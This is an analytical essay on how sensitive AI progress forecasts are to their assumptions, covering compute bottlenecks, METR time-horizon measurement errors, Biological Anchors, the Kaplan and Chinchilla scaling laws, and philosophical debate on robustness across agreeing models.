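| Returns fall as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The adjustments are all reasonable but rough, and the result is close to 1. Without the adjustment for techniques applied after training, the same steps give about 0.8, and the typical forecast changes from acceleration to slowdown.

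Davidson and Houlden allow for this by drawing r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which runs from a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2. They conclude that there is about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first. This is simply the share of their range above 1 on a logarithmic scale. If the range were centred on 0.8 with the same width, the chance would be about 40%. Either figure is more informative than a forecast with r fixed at 1.2, which would leave out the possibility of a slowdown.

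### Does a shortage of computing power stop it?

These calculations depend on another structural assumption, about what happens when AI labour becomes plentiful but computing power for experiments does not. Economists often describe such a case with the formula

pace = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is computing power, L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. The number ρ says how well one can replace the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1, then L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the pace can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's.

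Davidson and Houlden use the special case where ρ is zero, which has no maximum. They also assume that full automation would multiply research labour by 900, with 30 AIs replacing each researcher and each thinking 30 times as fast. The formula then gives these speeds, if we ignore duplicated work:

| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Maximum pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 times today's | none |
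| −0.1 | 17 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 4.8 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

If ρ is negative and ideas keep getting harder to find, progress eventually slows down however high r is.

Epoch AI used this to argue against an explosion. Economists have estimated a value for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI said that a bottleneck that strong would end the acceleration before software had improved tenfold, but that it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

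Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives several replies. The economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, but an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also get smarter and faster. Better software also lets a company run more experiments on the same chips.

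A sceptic could answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better software doesn't provide more of those. Forethought points out that the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a very tight bottleneck, though the number of researchers also grew and may have partly made up for the lost experiments.

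Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that the choice within this range makes little difference early on. This understates the difference, since 900 times the labour would make the pace of progress 10 times today's if ρ is −0.2 and 30 times if ρ is 0. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10% to 40% chance that, despite the bottleneck, effective compute for training would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

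*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the question in its title as hotly debated, and AI companies' budgets give mixed evidence. If researchers and computing power were poor substitutes, companies should have spent a growing share of their money on researchers as computing became cheaper. They haven't, which suggests that the two can replace each other. But experiments at the largest scale have become more expensive, and companies have been spending a larger share on computing, which suggests that they need those experiments.

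### When no setting of the inputs gives the answer someone expects

Davidson's model assumes a rate of investment growth. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates it by combining a compute-based model of AI development with models of automation and of economic growth. Users can change the inputs on a website and see how the modeled economy changes.

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the model in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He thought it handled the reinvestment of AI's earnings in new chip factories better than earlier models did, but the 95th-percentile scenario on the website was much milder than the takeoff he considered most likely. He suspected that the model's structure caused this and that changing the inputs could not make up for it. As far as he could tell, the model in effect left out AI becoming better and faster than people at research. He wasn't sure, because he had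 spent only about three hours on the review and had trouble with the website. He also couldn't tell whether some details, such as the computing power needed to run AI, affected the model's results.

If Greenblatt is right, varying GATE's inputs understates how uncertain takeoff is, because even the most extreme runs leave out the possibility he finds most likely. Users would have to change the model's equations to include it.

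Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent organisations test the core assumptions of influential takeoff models and compare the models' predictions with what happens, as others already do for climate and economic models. The reviewer of Davidson's report suggested starting the report's model in 2012 to see how well it predicts the following ten years of AI progress. The reviewer admitted that this would be an easy test, because Davidson had probably chosen some of the inputs to fit those years.

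## Why do large errors in some inputs hardly move forecasts based on scaling trends?

A tenfold error in METR's measurements would move its 2025 forecast by only around two years. Kwa and colleagues wrote that even with such an error, the trend pointed to AI agents doing a large share of software tasks that take days or weeks in under a decade. This arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the error is about the same for every AI METR measured and that the trend continues.

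### What a tenfold error costs

The best model in the paper, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, had a time horizon of 110 minutes. A working month of 167 hours is 91 times as long, which takes 6.5 doublings. At 207 days per doubling, AI would reach it in 3.7 years, at the end of 2028. If o3's true horizon was only 11 minutes, AI needs another 3.3 doublings, and the date moves back by 1.9 years. (The paper's central estimate was mid-2029, because o3 was above the trend line.)

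The same error shifts a forecast less when the trend is faster. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. A tenfold error therefore shifts the forecast by one year at the recent pace and by 2.1 years at the old one.

Kwa and colleagues also tested their forecast by altering the data at random, 10,000 times for each source of error. They resampled the tasks, the AI's attempts and the models, multiplied the human times by random factors, and tried ten combinations of statistical settings. The 80% interval for the date of a one-month horizon was about two years wide. Using only models from 2024 and 2025 made a much bigger difference, putting half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in that trend because it rested on seven models. They said most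 of their uncertainty was about whether the trend would change and whether it applied to real work, neither of which the test covered.

The trend did change. On the 207-day trend, o3's successors would have had a horizon of about 13 hours by November 2026. If the reported 40-hour horizon and 3.6-month doubling time are right, AI will reach a one-month horizon around the middle of 2027, a year before the early end of the interval. Measuring o3's horizon more carefully in 2025 would not have revealed this change.

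### When the error differs between models

If every AI's time horizon is wrong by the same factor, correcting the error doesn't change the doubling time. But if only the newer horizons are too high, correcting them flattens METR's trend line and lengthens the doubling time.

We can roughly estimate the difference by drawing a line through just two models. GPT-2, from early 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 came out 74 months later.

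| Error in the measured horizons | Corrected doubling time | Wait from o3 to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 months | 41 months |
| Both are ten times too high | 6.3 months | 62 months |
| Only o3's is ten times too high | 8.8 months | 87 months |

The same mistake about o3 costs 21 months if GPT-2 shares it and nearly four years if GPT-2 doesn't.

Kwa and colleagues had good reason to expect errors to be shared across models. Tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a test that includes easy ones will make every model look more capable. They also scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. AI did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both, as we would expect if messiness divides every model's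 horizon by a similar factor.

METR also found a possible counterexample in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark is a set of real problems from open-source software projects, with estimates of how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on this benchmark, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. This is probably because the estimates were too low for the easiest problems, which would make the weaker models' horizons too short and later progress look faster.

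In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their models perform on internal work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio were always 33, real work would be about five doublings behind, or 22 months at METR's more recent doubling time of 131 days. But Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. In that case, the delay gets longer as AI improves, and adding a fixed number of months can't correct the forecast.

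This is the right kind of evidence against METR's argument, though it isn't strong yet. Naam's benchmark horizons were converted from a different index of AI ability, not measured directly, and four months is a short period. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also be impossible. If a fifth of them were, no AI could reach 80% success at any task length.

### Why the results get shakier as tasks run out

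By March 2026 METR was running out of tasks that were difficult for the best AI. None of its roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours. Cotra counted 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

In a note that month, METR tested how much this model's estimated horizon, about 12 hours, depended on choices in the analysis. The last column below converts each result into a delay, assuming the doubling time stays at 131 days.

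| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | Delay in reaching any later threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Use only private tasks | 40% lower | 3.2 months |
| Use a different curve to relate success to task length | up to 35% lower | up to 2.7 months |
| Correct for noise in the task lengths | about 30% lower, but very uncertain | about 2.2 months |
| Treat all tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10–15% lower | up to 1 month |

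These errors matter little as long as the doubling time is fixed. But they could also change the doubling time, because older models' horizons moved less. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about five hours. Going from that to Opus 4.6's 12 hours means doubling every two months. On private tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by 5–10% or less. If we leave Opus 4.5 at five hours, the doubling time becomes 4.8 months. Two models are too few to fit a trend to, but anyone who wants to know whether progress has recently sped up has to rely heavily on the newest models.

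The different curves had a curious effect. They lowered the 50% horizon but raised the 80% horizon, by up to 100%. METR's formula for an AI's chance of success on a task of length t is

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an AI completes 70% of three-hour tasks, and there are hardly any longer tasks to test it on. If β is 1, its 50% horizon is 7 hours and its 80% horizon is 1.7 hours. If β is 0.6, they are 12.3 hours and 1.2 hours. The flatter curve starts falling earlier but takes longer to reach 50%.

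METR could see which curve was right if it had plenty of 10-hour and 20-hour tasks. When there are few of these, very short tasks strongly affect which curve is chosen. In this example, the steep curve predicts that the AI fails 0.2% of one-minute tasks, and the flat curve predicts 2%. AIs do occasionally fail trivial tasks, so the fitting procedure selects the flat curve. When METR pretended that Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved.

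A few tasks can also make a large difference. The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems whose solutions are public. Opus 4.6 reliably solved several that Opus 4.5 had often failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores were probably genuine. Also, many of the longest tasks have lengths that are rough estimates, and the highest of a set of rough estimates are usually too high.

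METR concluded that reasonable choices mostly gave results within its published intervals, which were already very wide. The choice of tasks alone could often halve or double a horizon. In May, METR added a warning to its page of current measurements that anything above 16 hours was unreliable.

### Are all doublings equally hard?

Counting doublings treats the step from three minutes to 30 as equal to the step from 30 minutes to five hours. METR assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. To test this, Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that difficulty hardly increases between two and 30 minutes. An AI that improves slightly can therefore cross this range quickly, without becoming ten times better in any other sense. Their model was also better than the straight line at predicting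 AIs' success on tasks it had not been fitted to.

They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding matters for extrapolation. If difficulty barely rises with task length in one range, it could stay flat or rise steeply beyond 30 hours, where the suite they studied has no tasks. Cotra suspects that length itself may add little difficulty to long tasks, because people can usually divide a year-long project into smaller pieces. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage much larger projects by splitting up the work, though she doubts that this would fully succeed. The time horizon might then double several more times in almost no time, or stop being a useful measure.

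METR has since built harder tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but AI was weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

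Another analysis that month, by ErnestScribbler, accounted for people who tried METR's tasks and failed. This raised horizons by 28–47%, or about half a doubling. Correcting the errors in the table above would mostly lower horizons, so the corrections may partly cancel.

### Twelve orders of magnitude

Before forecasts used time horizons, the best-known timeline forecast was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, usually called Biological Anchors. It estimated how much computation would be needed to train a transformative AI and when someone could afford it. Nobody knew how much would be needed, so Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, including one from the computing power of a human brain and another from all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the history of evolution.

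Critics mocked these anchors, some of which were many orders of magnitude apart. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander found that they had hardly mattered. The forecast barely changes if you keep only the anchor he considers most plausible, a human brain that has to handle tasks lasting hours to days.

Large errors in some inputs hardly move these forecasts partly because the high and low anchors balance each other. Suppose three equally weighted anchors are 10²⁹, 10³⁵ and 10⁴¹ operations. The average exponent is 35, and dropping the two outer anchors leaves it at 35. Dropping only the highest would lower it to 32. So the test shows that the anchors were roughly symmetrical, not that each was unimportant. Dropping both outer anchors would also make very early and very late dates look less likely, even if the middle of the forecast did not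 change.

The other reason, as with METR, is exponential growth. GPT-3, the leading language model in 2020, was trained with about 10²³ operations, and by Alexander's account AI needed about twelve orders of magnitude more. The forecast assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, so a tenfold error in the requirement would shift the date by less than two years.

Actual growth was 10.7-fold a year. Most of the gap from Cotra's forecast came from algorithms. Cotra expected them to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, but they became about three times as efficient each year.

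| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Effect of a tenfold error in the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold, as assumed | 21.6 | 1.8 years |
| 8.3-fold, with only algorithms corrected | 13.1 | 1.1 years |
| 10.7-fold, as observed | 11.7 | 1.0 year |

At the assumed growth rate, the requirement would have to be about 300,000 times lower to bring the date forward as much as correcting the growth rate does. These are simplified calculations, and the report's own median was around 2050. Alexander also describes a recalculation of Davidson's later model that uses the observed rates and gives 2030.

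Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for an AI that doesn't exist yet. Without that adjustment, the wait in the table would have been 18 years. Later research found that measured progress could differ by a factor of ten depending on the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

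Cotra was open about this. She wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and readers could change the settings themselves. But the report gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. One reason, which Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research had pointed out, is that the model used single values for key rates and so understated its uncertainty. It used a wide range for the requirement, where even a large error hardly moves the forecast, but fixed the growth rates, where a small error moves it a lot.

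### Was it all Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the whole report came down to one assumption, that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law is the long-running trend of computer chips getting exponentially better, which makes computation cheaper. If computation keeps getting cheaper forever, people will eventually have enough of it to train an AI by any method, even simulating evolution.

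Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth, and that the report was still useful because it calculated a date. He adds that AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption that the law would hold mattered little. But he credits nostalgebraist with seeing that an elaborate model can depend on one or two numbers, and with briefly criticizing the estimate for algorithms.

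The meteor comparison is too generous because the growth rate determines the date, unlike the chance of a meteor. Nostalgebraist's objection works against the conclusion that AI will arrive eventually, because assuming endless exponential growth guarantees that any finite requirement will be passed. The objection is weaker against the date, which changes by ten years between the first and last rows of the table.

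The anchors are unimportant only if growth continues. Suppose effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year for 15 years, a total of a little over eight orders of magnitude, and then stops. If AI needs eight orders of magnitude, it arrives after about 14 years, and if it needs nine, it never arrives. A tenfold error, which would shift the date by less than two years if growth continued, now determines whether the forecast has a date. Anyone who expects growth to stall therefore has good reason to argue about the anchors.

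### Always thirty years away

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, raised a different suspicion. He cited a half-joking law from the writer Charles Platt that any AI forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. The 2020 report's median was 2050, and Yudkowsky suggested that its loosely constrained inputs had allowed its authors to arrive at the usual thirty years.

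If he were right, the formulas would not show why the output is insensitive to the inputs. The reason would be that forecasters look for mistakes when their first attempt gives 2100 but accept the result when it gives 2050.

Karnofsky (2021) defended the forecast, which he had used heavily as one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. His own median was 40 years, and he knew people who had read the same report and expected transformative AI within 15, so not every reader settled on 30. He also thought "a few decades" had been a good guess for the past few decades. He considered the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI by 2010–2020 impressive for its time.

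The second point helps Moravec more than the 2020 report. If AI arrives in 2030, a forecast that it was 30 years away was right in 2000 but 20 years too long in 2020. The first point is stronger, though readers who reach different dates may be relying on their own views more than on the report.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) provides some data on the supposed law from 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. The research group AI Impacts later corrected the dataset and found that predictions made before and after 2000 put human-level AI a similar number of years away. If forecasters had been converging on a fixed date, the later predictions should have put it fewer years away.

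A commenter on Karnofsky's post fitted a line to past predictions, which suggested that a forecast made in 2020 should predict a wait of more than 30 years. After the commenter removed every prediction beyond 2100, a cut-off they admitted was arbitrary, the fit looked more consistent with Platt's law, with a median wait of 25 years.

A forecast that always puts AI the same number of years away isn't necessarily biased. Someone who thinks AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving each year, whatever has happened so far, will always have a median of 30 years, but they aren't learning anything from AI progress. The Biological Anchors method, by contrast, should give a shorter wait as computation gets cheaper. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040, which cut the wait from 30 years in 2020 to 18. Many forecasters now expect AI even sooner.

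### A scaling law that came from the experiments

Errors in growth rates matter for AI companies too. A company with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many models and found that how well they predicted text followed smooth trends over a huge range of sizes. Details such as a model's depth and width made little difference. The best model size grew in proportion to computation raised to the power 0.73, while the amount of data grew with a power of only 0.27.

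In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise with over 400 models and found that both powers were about 0.5.

| Increase in computation | Model size, 2020 rule | Data, 2020 rule | Model size and data, 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.4-fold | 1.9-fold | 3.2-fold each |
| 1,000-fold | 155-fold | 6.5-fold | 32-fold each |
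| 1,000,000-fold | 24,000-fold | 42-fold | 1,000-fold each |

To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (pieces of text). DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, with about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla did better on most tests.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. The 2020 experiments had used the same schedule for runs of different lengths, so shorter runs stopped before the learning rate had come down, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

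In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and found other causes for it by removing them one at a time. The original experiments had left out the computation in a model's final layer, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and not adjusted the training settings to each model's size. Correcting these three things brought the result into line with Chinchilla's, and the learning-rate schedule turned out not to be essential.

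Also in 2024, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song found that much of the difference came from how Kaplan and colleagues had counted parameters. Kaplan's team had left out the parameters that convert words into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model and a tiny share of a big one. When Pearce and Song applied the same counting rule to small models that followed Chinchilla's law, they got a power close to 0.73.

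The original team varied many things, but not the counting rule or the warm-up. Both affected small models more than large ones, so they changed the slope of the trend as well as its level. The model sizes predicted by the two scaling rules differ by a factor of only 1.7 at ten times the computation, but by a factor of 24 at a million times.

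## Does agreement among several models show that their conclusion is right?

A second team exposed the error in the 2020 scaling law when it ran its own experiments and got a different answer. If the teams had agreed, most people would have trusted the law more. Forecasters, too, often become more confident when several models of AI progress give similar dates. But models are partly false, and biologists and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how strongly their agreement supports a conclusion.

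### Independent lies

A faithful model of how species evolve in changing environments might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, some of which would take a lifetime to measure. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) recommended instead building several simple models that share a biological assumption but simplify the problem differently. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if the models all lead to similar results, biologists have what he called a robust theorem, which doesn't depend on the details of any one model.

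His example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. One of his models had two distinct habitats, another had a continuous range of habitats, and a third added a simple genetic mechanism. All three supported the claim.

Levins also described a case of agreement that he didn't trust. In the standard equation for population growth,

x′ = r × x × (K − x)/K

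x is the population, r is its natural growth rate and K is the number of animals the environment can support. The equation implies that species with a higher r have smaller populations on average. A very different model, with many predators and prey, gave the same result. But in both models a high r also makes an oversized population crash faster, which biologists never meant r to include. If outside predators kill a fraction p of the animals each year, the result can reverse, because the population settles at K × (1 − p/r). With K at 1,000 and p at 10%, that is 500 animals if r is 20% and 800 if r is 50%.

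Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models isn't evidence about the world. *Robustness Analysis* (Weisberg 2005) sets out their argument. If we know that at least one of the models is true, anything they all imply must be true. But biologists nearly always know that all their models are false, or don't know whether any is true, and in either case agreement proves nothing. Levins replied that he had never meant agreement between models to replace observation, which guides the choice of the common assumption and later tests the predictions.

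### What a robust theorem says

Weisberg's answer to Orzack and Sober uses a simple model of predators and prey. Prey multiply at rate r and predators die at rate m. Predators catch prey at a rate set by a, and each catch produces b new predators. The average number of predators over time is r/a, and the average number of prey is m/(a × b).

Suppose these averages are 100 predators and 500 prey, with r at 1 and m at 0.5. A pesticide that kills both species lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7. The averages become 80 predators and 700 prey, so the pesticide has increased the number of prey. Biologists call this the Volterra principle.

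The simple model also predicts that both populations will rise and fall forever. If we add a limit of 2,000 on the number of prey the land can feed, the cycles die out. But the pesticide still raises the prey from 500 to 700 and lowers the predators from 75 to 52. The principle also holds in a model that limits how much each predator can eat.

Weisberg concludes that biologists should look for the structure that the agreeing models share, and then state the theorem as a conditional. If prey growth mostly controls the number of predators, and predator deaths mostly control the number of prey, then a general pesticide will favour the prey, other things being equal. The theorem doesn't show that any particular lake or forest has this structure, so biologists still have to check that it does and that nothing else interferes.

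### When are the lies independent?

Economists often replace one false assumption with another. In 1991 Paul Krugman modelled why industry gathers in one region, and assumed that a fraction of every shipment melts in transit, like an iceberg. Later economists assumed a different transport cost and different consumer preferences, and in their models industry still gathered in one region under similar conditions.

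In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) argue that this should make us more confident that the result comes from the economic mechanism the models share rather than from the iceberg assumption. They distinguish such mathematical conveniences from assumptions that leave out a real cause. For example, when economists added a cost for shipping farm goods, they found that a high cost kept industry spread out. This revealed another cause but didn't discredit the original mechanism.

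Their argument requires the false assumptions to be independent, meaning that economists have no reason to think that if one assumption produces a certain error, its replacement will produce the same error. Suppose a result has a 50% chance of being true, every model produces it if it is true, and each model has a 30% chance of producing it if it is false. If one model produces the result, the chance that it is true rises to 77%. If three models produce it, the chance rises to 97% if their errors are unrelated, but stays at 77% if they always make the same errors.

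In *The epistemic value of independent lies*, Harris (2021) argues that such models can't meet the condition. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all show 300 pounds, the obvious explanation is that the person weighs 300 pounds. Someone who already knew the weight would learn nothing about one scale's reading from another's. But someone who learns that one model gives a result should expect the same result from another model with the same core, even if they already knew the result was true. The weight also causes the scales' readings, while nothing comparable connects the world to the conclusions of a set of equations.

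*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to Harris, accepts that the condition fails but argues that agreement still has some value. Each time economists replace a false assumption and get the same result, they show that the result didn't depend on that assumption, which justifies a little more confidence in it. High confidence requires every assumption in the models to be either true or shown to be unnecessary. The philosopher Corey Dethier is more optimistic, and holds that agreement among sufficiently varied models can confirm a hypothesis just as agreement among experiments can.

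The reply to Harris seems right, and forecasters can apply it. Before counting how many models agree, they can list the false or doubtful assumptions that all the models share.

### Many runs of one model

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues, used a computer model called World3 to simulate population, farming, industry, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. In the standard run, the world runs out of non-renewable resources by the middle of the 21st century, and industry, food production and population fall steeply. If the world starts with twice the resources, industry grows larger and pollution causes the collapse a few decades later than in the standard run.

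Meadows, Randers and Meadows later described the book as presenting 12 scenarios. Most of them ended in collapse. A 1972 review in the *New York Times* said that the simulations "invariably end in collapse", which Turner (2014) rightly calls false. In some runs, people limited population and industrial growth early enough to avoid collapse.

All the scenarios came from one model, World3, which is a set of about 150 equations. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) describes a programmer's attempt to rebuild it line by line. The equations contain more than 400 constants and starting values, along with many choices about how to combine variables, which are harder to notice. For example, health services, nutrition, pollution and crowding all affect life expectancy, and World3 multiplies their effects. If it added them instead, a complete failure of health services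 would reduce life expectancy far less.

A group at the University of Sussex changed the structure of World3 in *Models of Doom* (1973). They added continuing technical progress to parts of the model that lacked it and found that this could postpone collapse indefinitely. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, likewise objected that the model allowed too little for new technology and for replacing scarce materials with plentiful ones.

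A much simpler calculation shows why this matters more than the size of the stock. Suppose output grows by 3% a year and uses up a single resource.

| Supply at today's rate of use | Resource needed per unit of output | Time until it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| 250 years | Constant | 71 years |
| 500 years | Constant | 92 years |
| 2,500 years | Constant | 144 years |
| 250 years | Falls 2% a year | 125 years |
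| 250 years | Falls 4% a year | Never |

In the first version, the resource would always run out, even if someone tried a hundred different stocks. But a defender of World3 could fairly say that the last row avoids the problem only by assumption, since nobody can build a car from almost no material. The dispute is about how long technical progress can continue, and more runs of either version won't settle it.

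The modelers stood by their model and made only subtle changes to it in 1992 and 2004. Their 1992 sequel, *Beyond the Limits*, called collapse the most likely result without significant change, but presented its first scenario as only one possible future. Turner also complains that Nordhaus judged single equations in isolation and ignored the feedback between them.

Turner had earlier compared World3 with data for 1970 to 2000 and reported a close match. This supports the model's account of growth, but the predicted collapse comes after those decades, so a model without a collapse could have matched the data too. Researchers at Anglia Ruskin University have since refitted World3 to newer data and found the same overall behaviour with a later collapse, according to Cambridge Network's *Innovations delay population collapse*. Refitting adjusts the model's constants but keeps its equations,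 so it tests the equations much less than the constants.

### A model with 33 parameters and a model with 8

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model with the *AI Futures Model*. The new model extrapolates METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AI needs to do all of a company's coding. It then simulates how quickly effective compute grows as AI takes over coding and, later, "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. The developers say that data support only some of the parameter values and the rest are intuitive guesses.

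With Eli Lifland's median settings, the model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, about five years later than the AI 2027 model did on the same basis. The developers say their views changed more because of better modelling than because of new evidence. About two of the five years come from assuming that AI has a smaller effect on research before it can automate all coding. In January 2026 they fixed another problem, which moved the coding date back slightly and made takeoff a little slower.

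They also published a sensitivity analysis, and the five main sliders on the model's website control the inputs with the largest effects. The shape of growth in time horizons is again one of the most important choices. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, full automation of coding arrives five years later, in 2034, if horizons grow exponentially instead of superexponentially. If growth is exponential and horizons double every four months, as they had recently, it arrives in 2030.

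Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's 2025 time-horizon paper, found that the AI Futures Model's date could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on the setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets. He doubted that anyone could measure this setting well, and built a smaller model without it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, describes the smaller model, which has 8 parameters compared with the AI Futures Model's 33 and took about 15 hours to build and write up.

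| | AI Futures Model | Kwa's version |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of AI ability | Effective compute | Effective compute |
| Improving software | Gets harder over time | Gets harder over time |
| Growth in computing | Slows down | Nearly the same projection after 2030 |
| Share of work AI can automate | Follows an S-shaped curve and can reach 100% | Follows an S-shaped curve but never reaches 100% |
| Time horizons | Determine the ability needed to automate coding | Left out |
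| Superexponential growth in ability | Possible | Left out |
| Research taste | Separate from coding | Left out |
| Doing more of the automated tasks to make up for slow human ones | Helps slightly | Doesn't help |
| Unlimited computing with fixed labour | Limited progress | Unlimited progress |

Kwa intended most of these changes to be conservative, though the last one makes the predicted arrival of AI earlier. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032.

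A rough calculation shows where this date comes from. Kwa assumes that at the start of 2026 software was improving fivefold a year and computing was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI could already automate 37.5% of AI research, and going from 50% to 73% takes 17 times as much effective compute. At that rate, going from 37.5% to 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. With 13-fold annual growth, that takes 5.7 years, until September 2031. In the full model, automation speeds up this growth and the later slowdown in computing reduces it.

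The date depends heavily on the speed of automation. If going from 50% to 73% takes 4.5 times as much effective compute, the low end of Kwa's range, the same calculation gives the start of 2029. At the high end, 67 times as much, it gives the middle of 2034.

### Is the larger model robust to simplification?

Kwa judges the AI Futures Model's conclusions to be "fairly robust to simplifications". The similar dates do show that a forecast of the early 2030s doesn't require time horizons, superexponential growth or a separate account of research taste.

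But the December 2031 date is for a superhuman coder, while the 2032 date is for automating 99% of AI research, including the choice of experiments. The models also share their measure of ability, the S-shaped curve and much of their projection for computing. Kwa took the parameter values partly from other timeline models, so the inputs aren't independent either. And because the small model leaves out superhuman research taste, it can't be used to check the larger one's predictions about takeoff.

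The larger model is still sensitive to its growth setting, which can move the date by 21 years. The small model gives a narrower range partly because it has no such setting. Leaving the setting out is an improvement if direct estimates of automation are more reliable than time horizons, as Kwa believes. But if horizons grow superexponentially, the small model will forecast progress that is too slow.

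Kwa's treatment of labour is a better example of a result that holds for a known reason. Kwa tried values between 12% and 35% for labour's share of research input, with computing making up the rest, and found little effect on the date because both inputs grow quickly. Suppose labour, including AI's contribution, grows threefold a year and computing grows 2.6-fold. The combined input then grows 2.6-fold with a labour share of 12% and 2.7-fold with a share of 35%. Knowing this reason, we can also predict when the labour share would matter a great deal. If computing stopped growing, the combined input would grow 1.14-fold with the lower share and 1.47-fold with the higher one.

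### How much research can AI already do?

Kwa assumed that in January 2026 AI could automate between 25% and 50% of AI research tasks, making human researchers 1.33 to 2 times as productive. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

Anthropic's measure differs from Kwa's. Anthropic used its own models' ratings to count work that Claude led under human supervision. An AI could automate many small tasks without leading any projects, so Anthropic's February figure doesn't refute Kwa's January figure.

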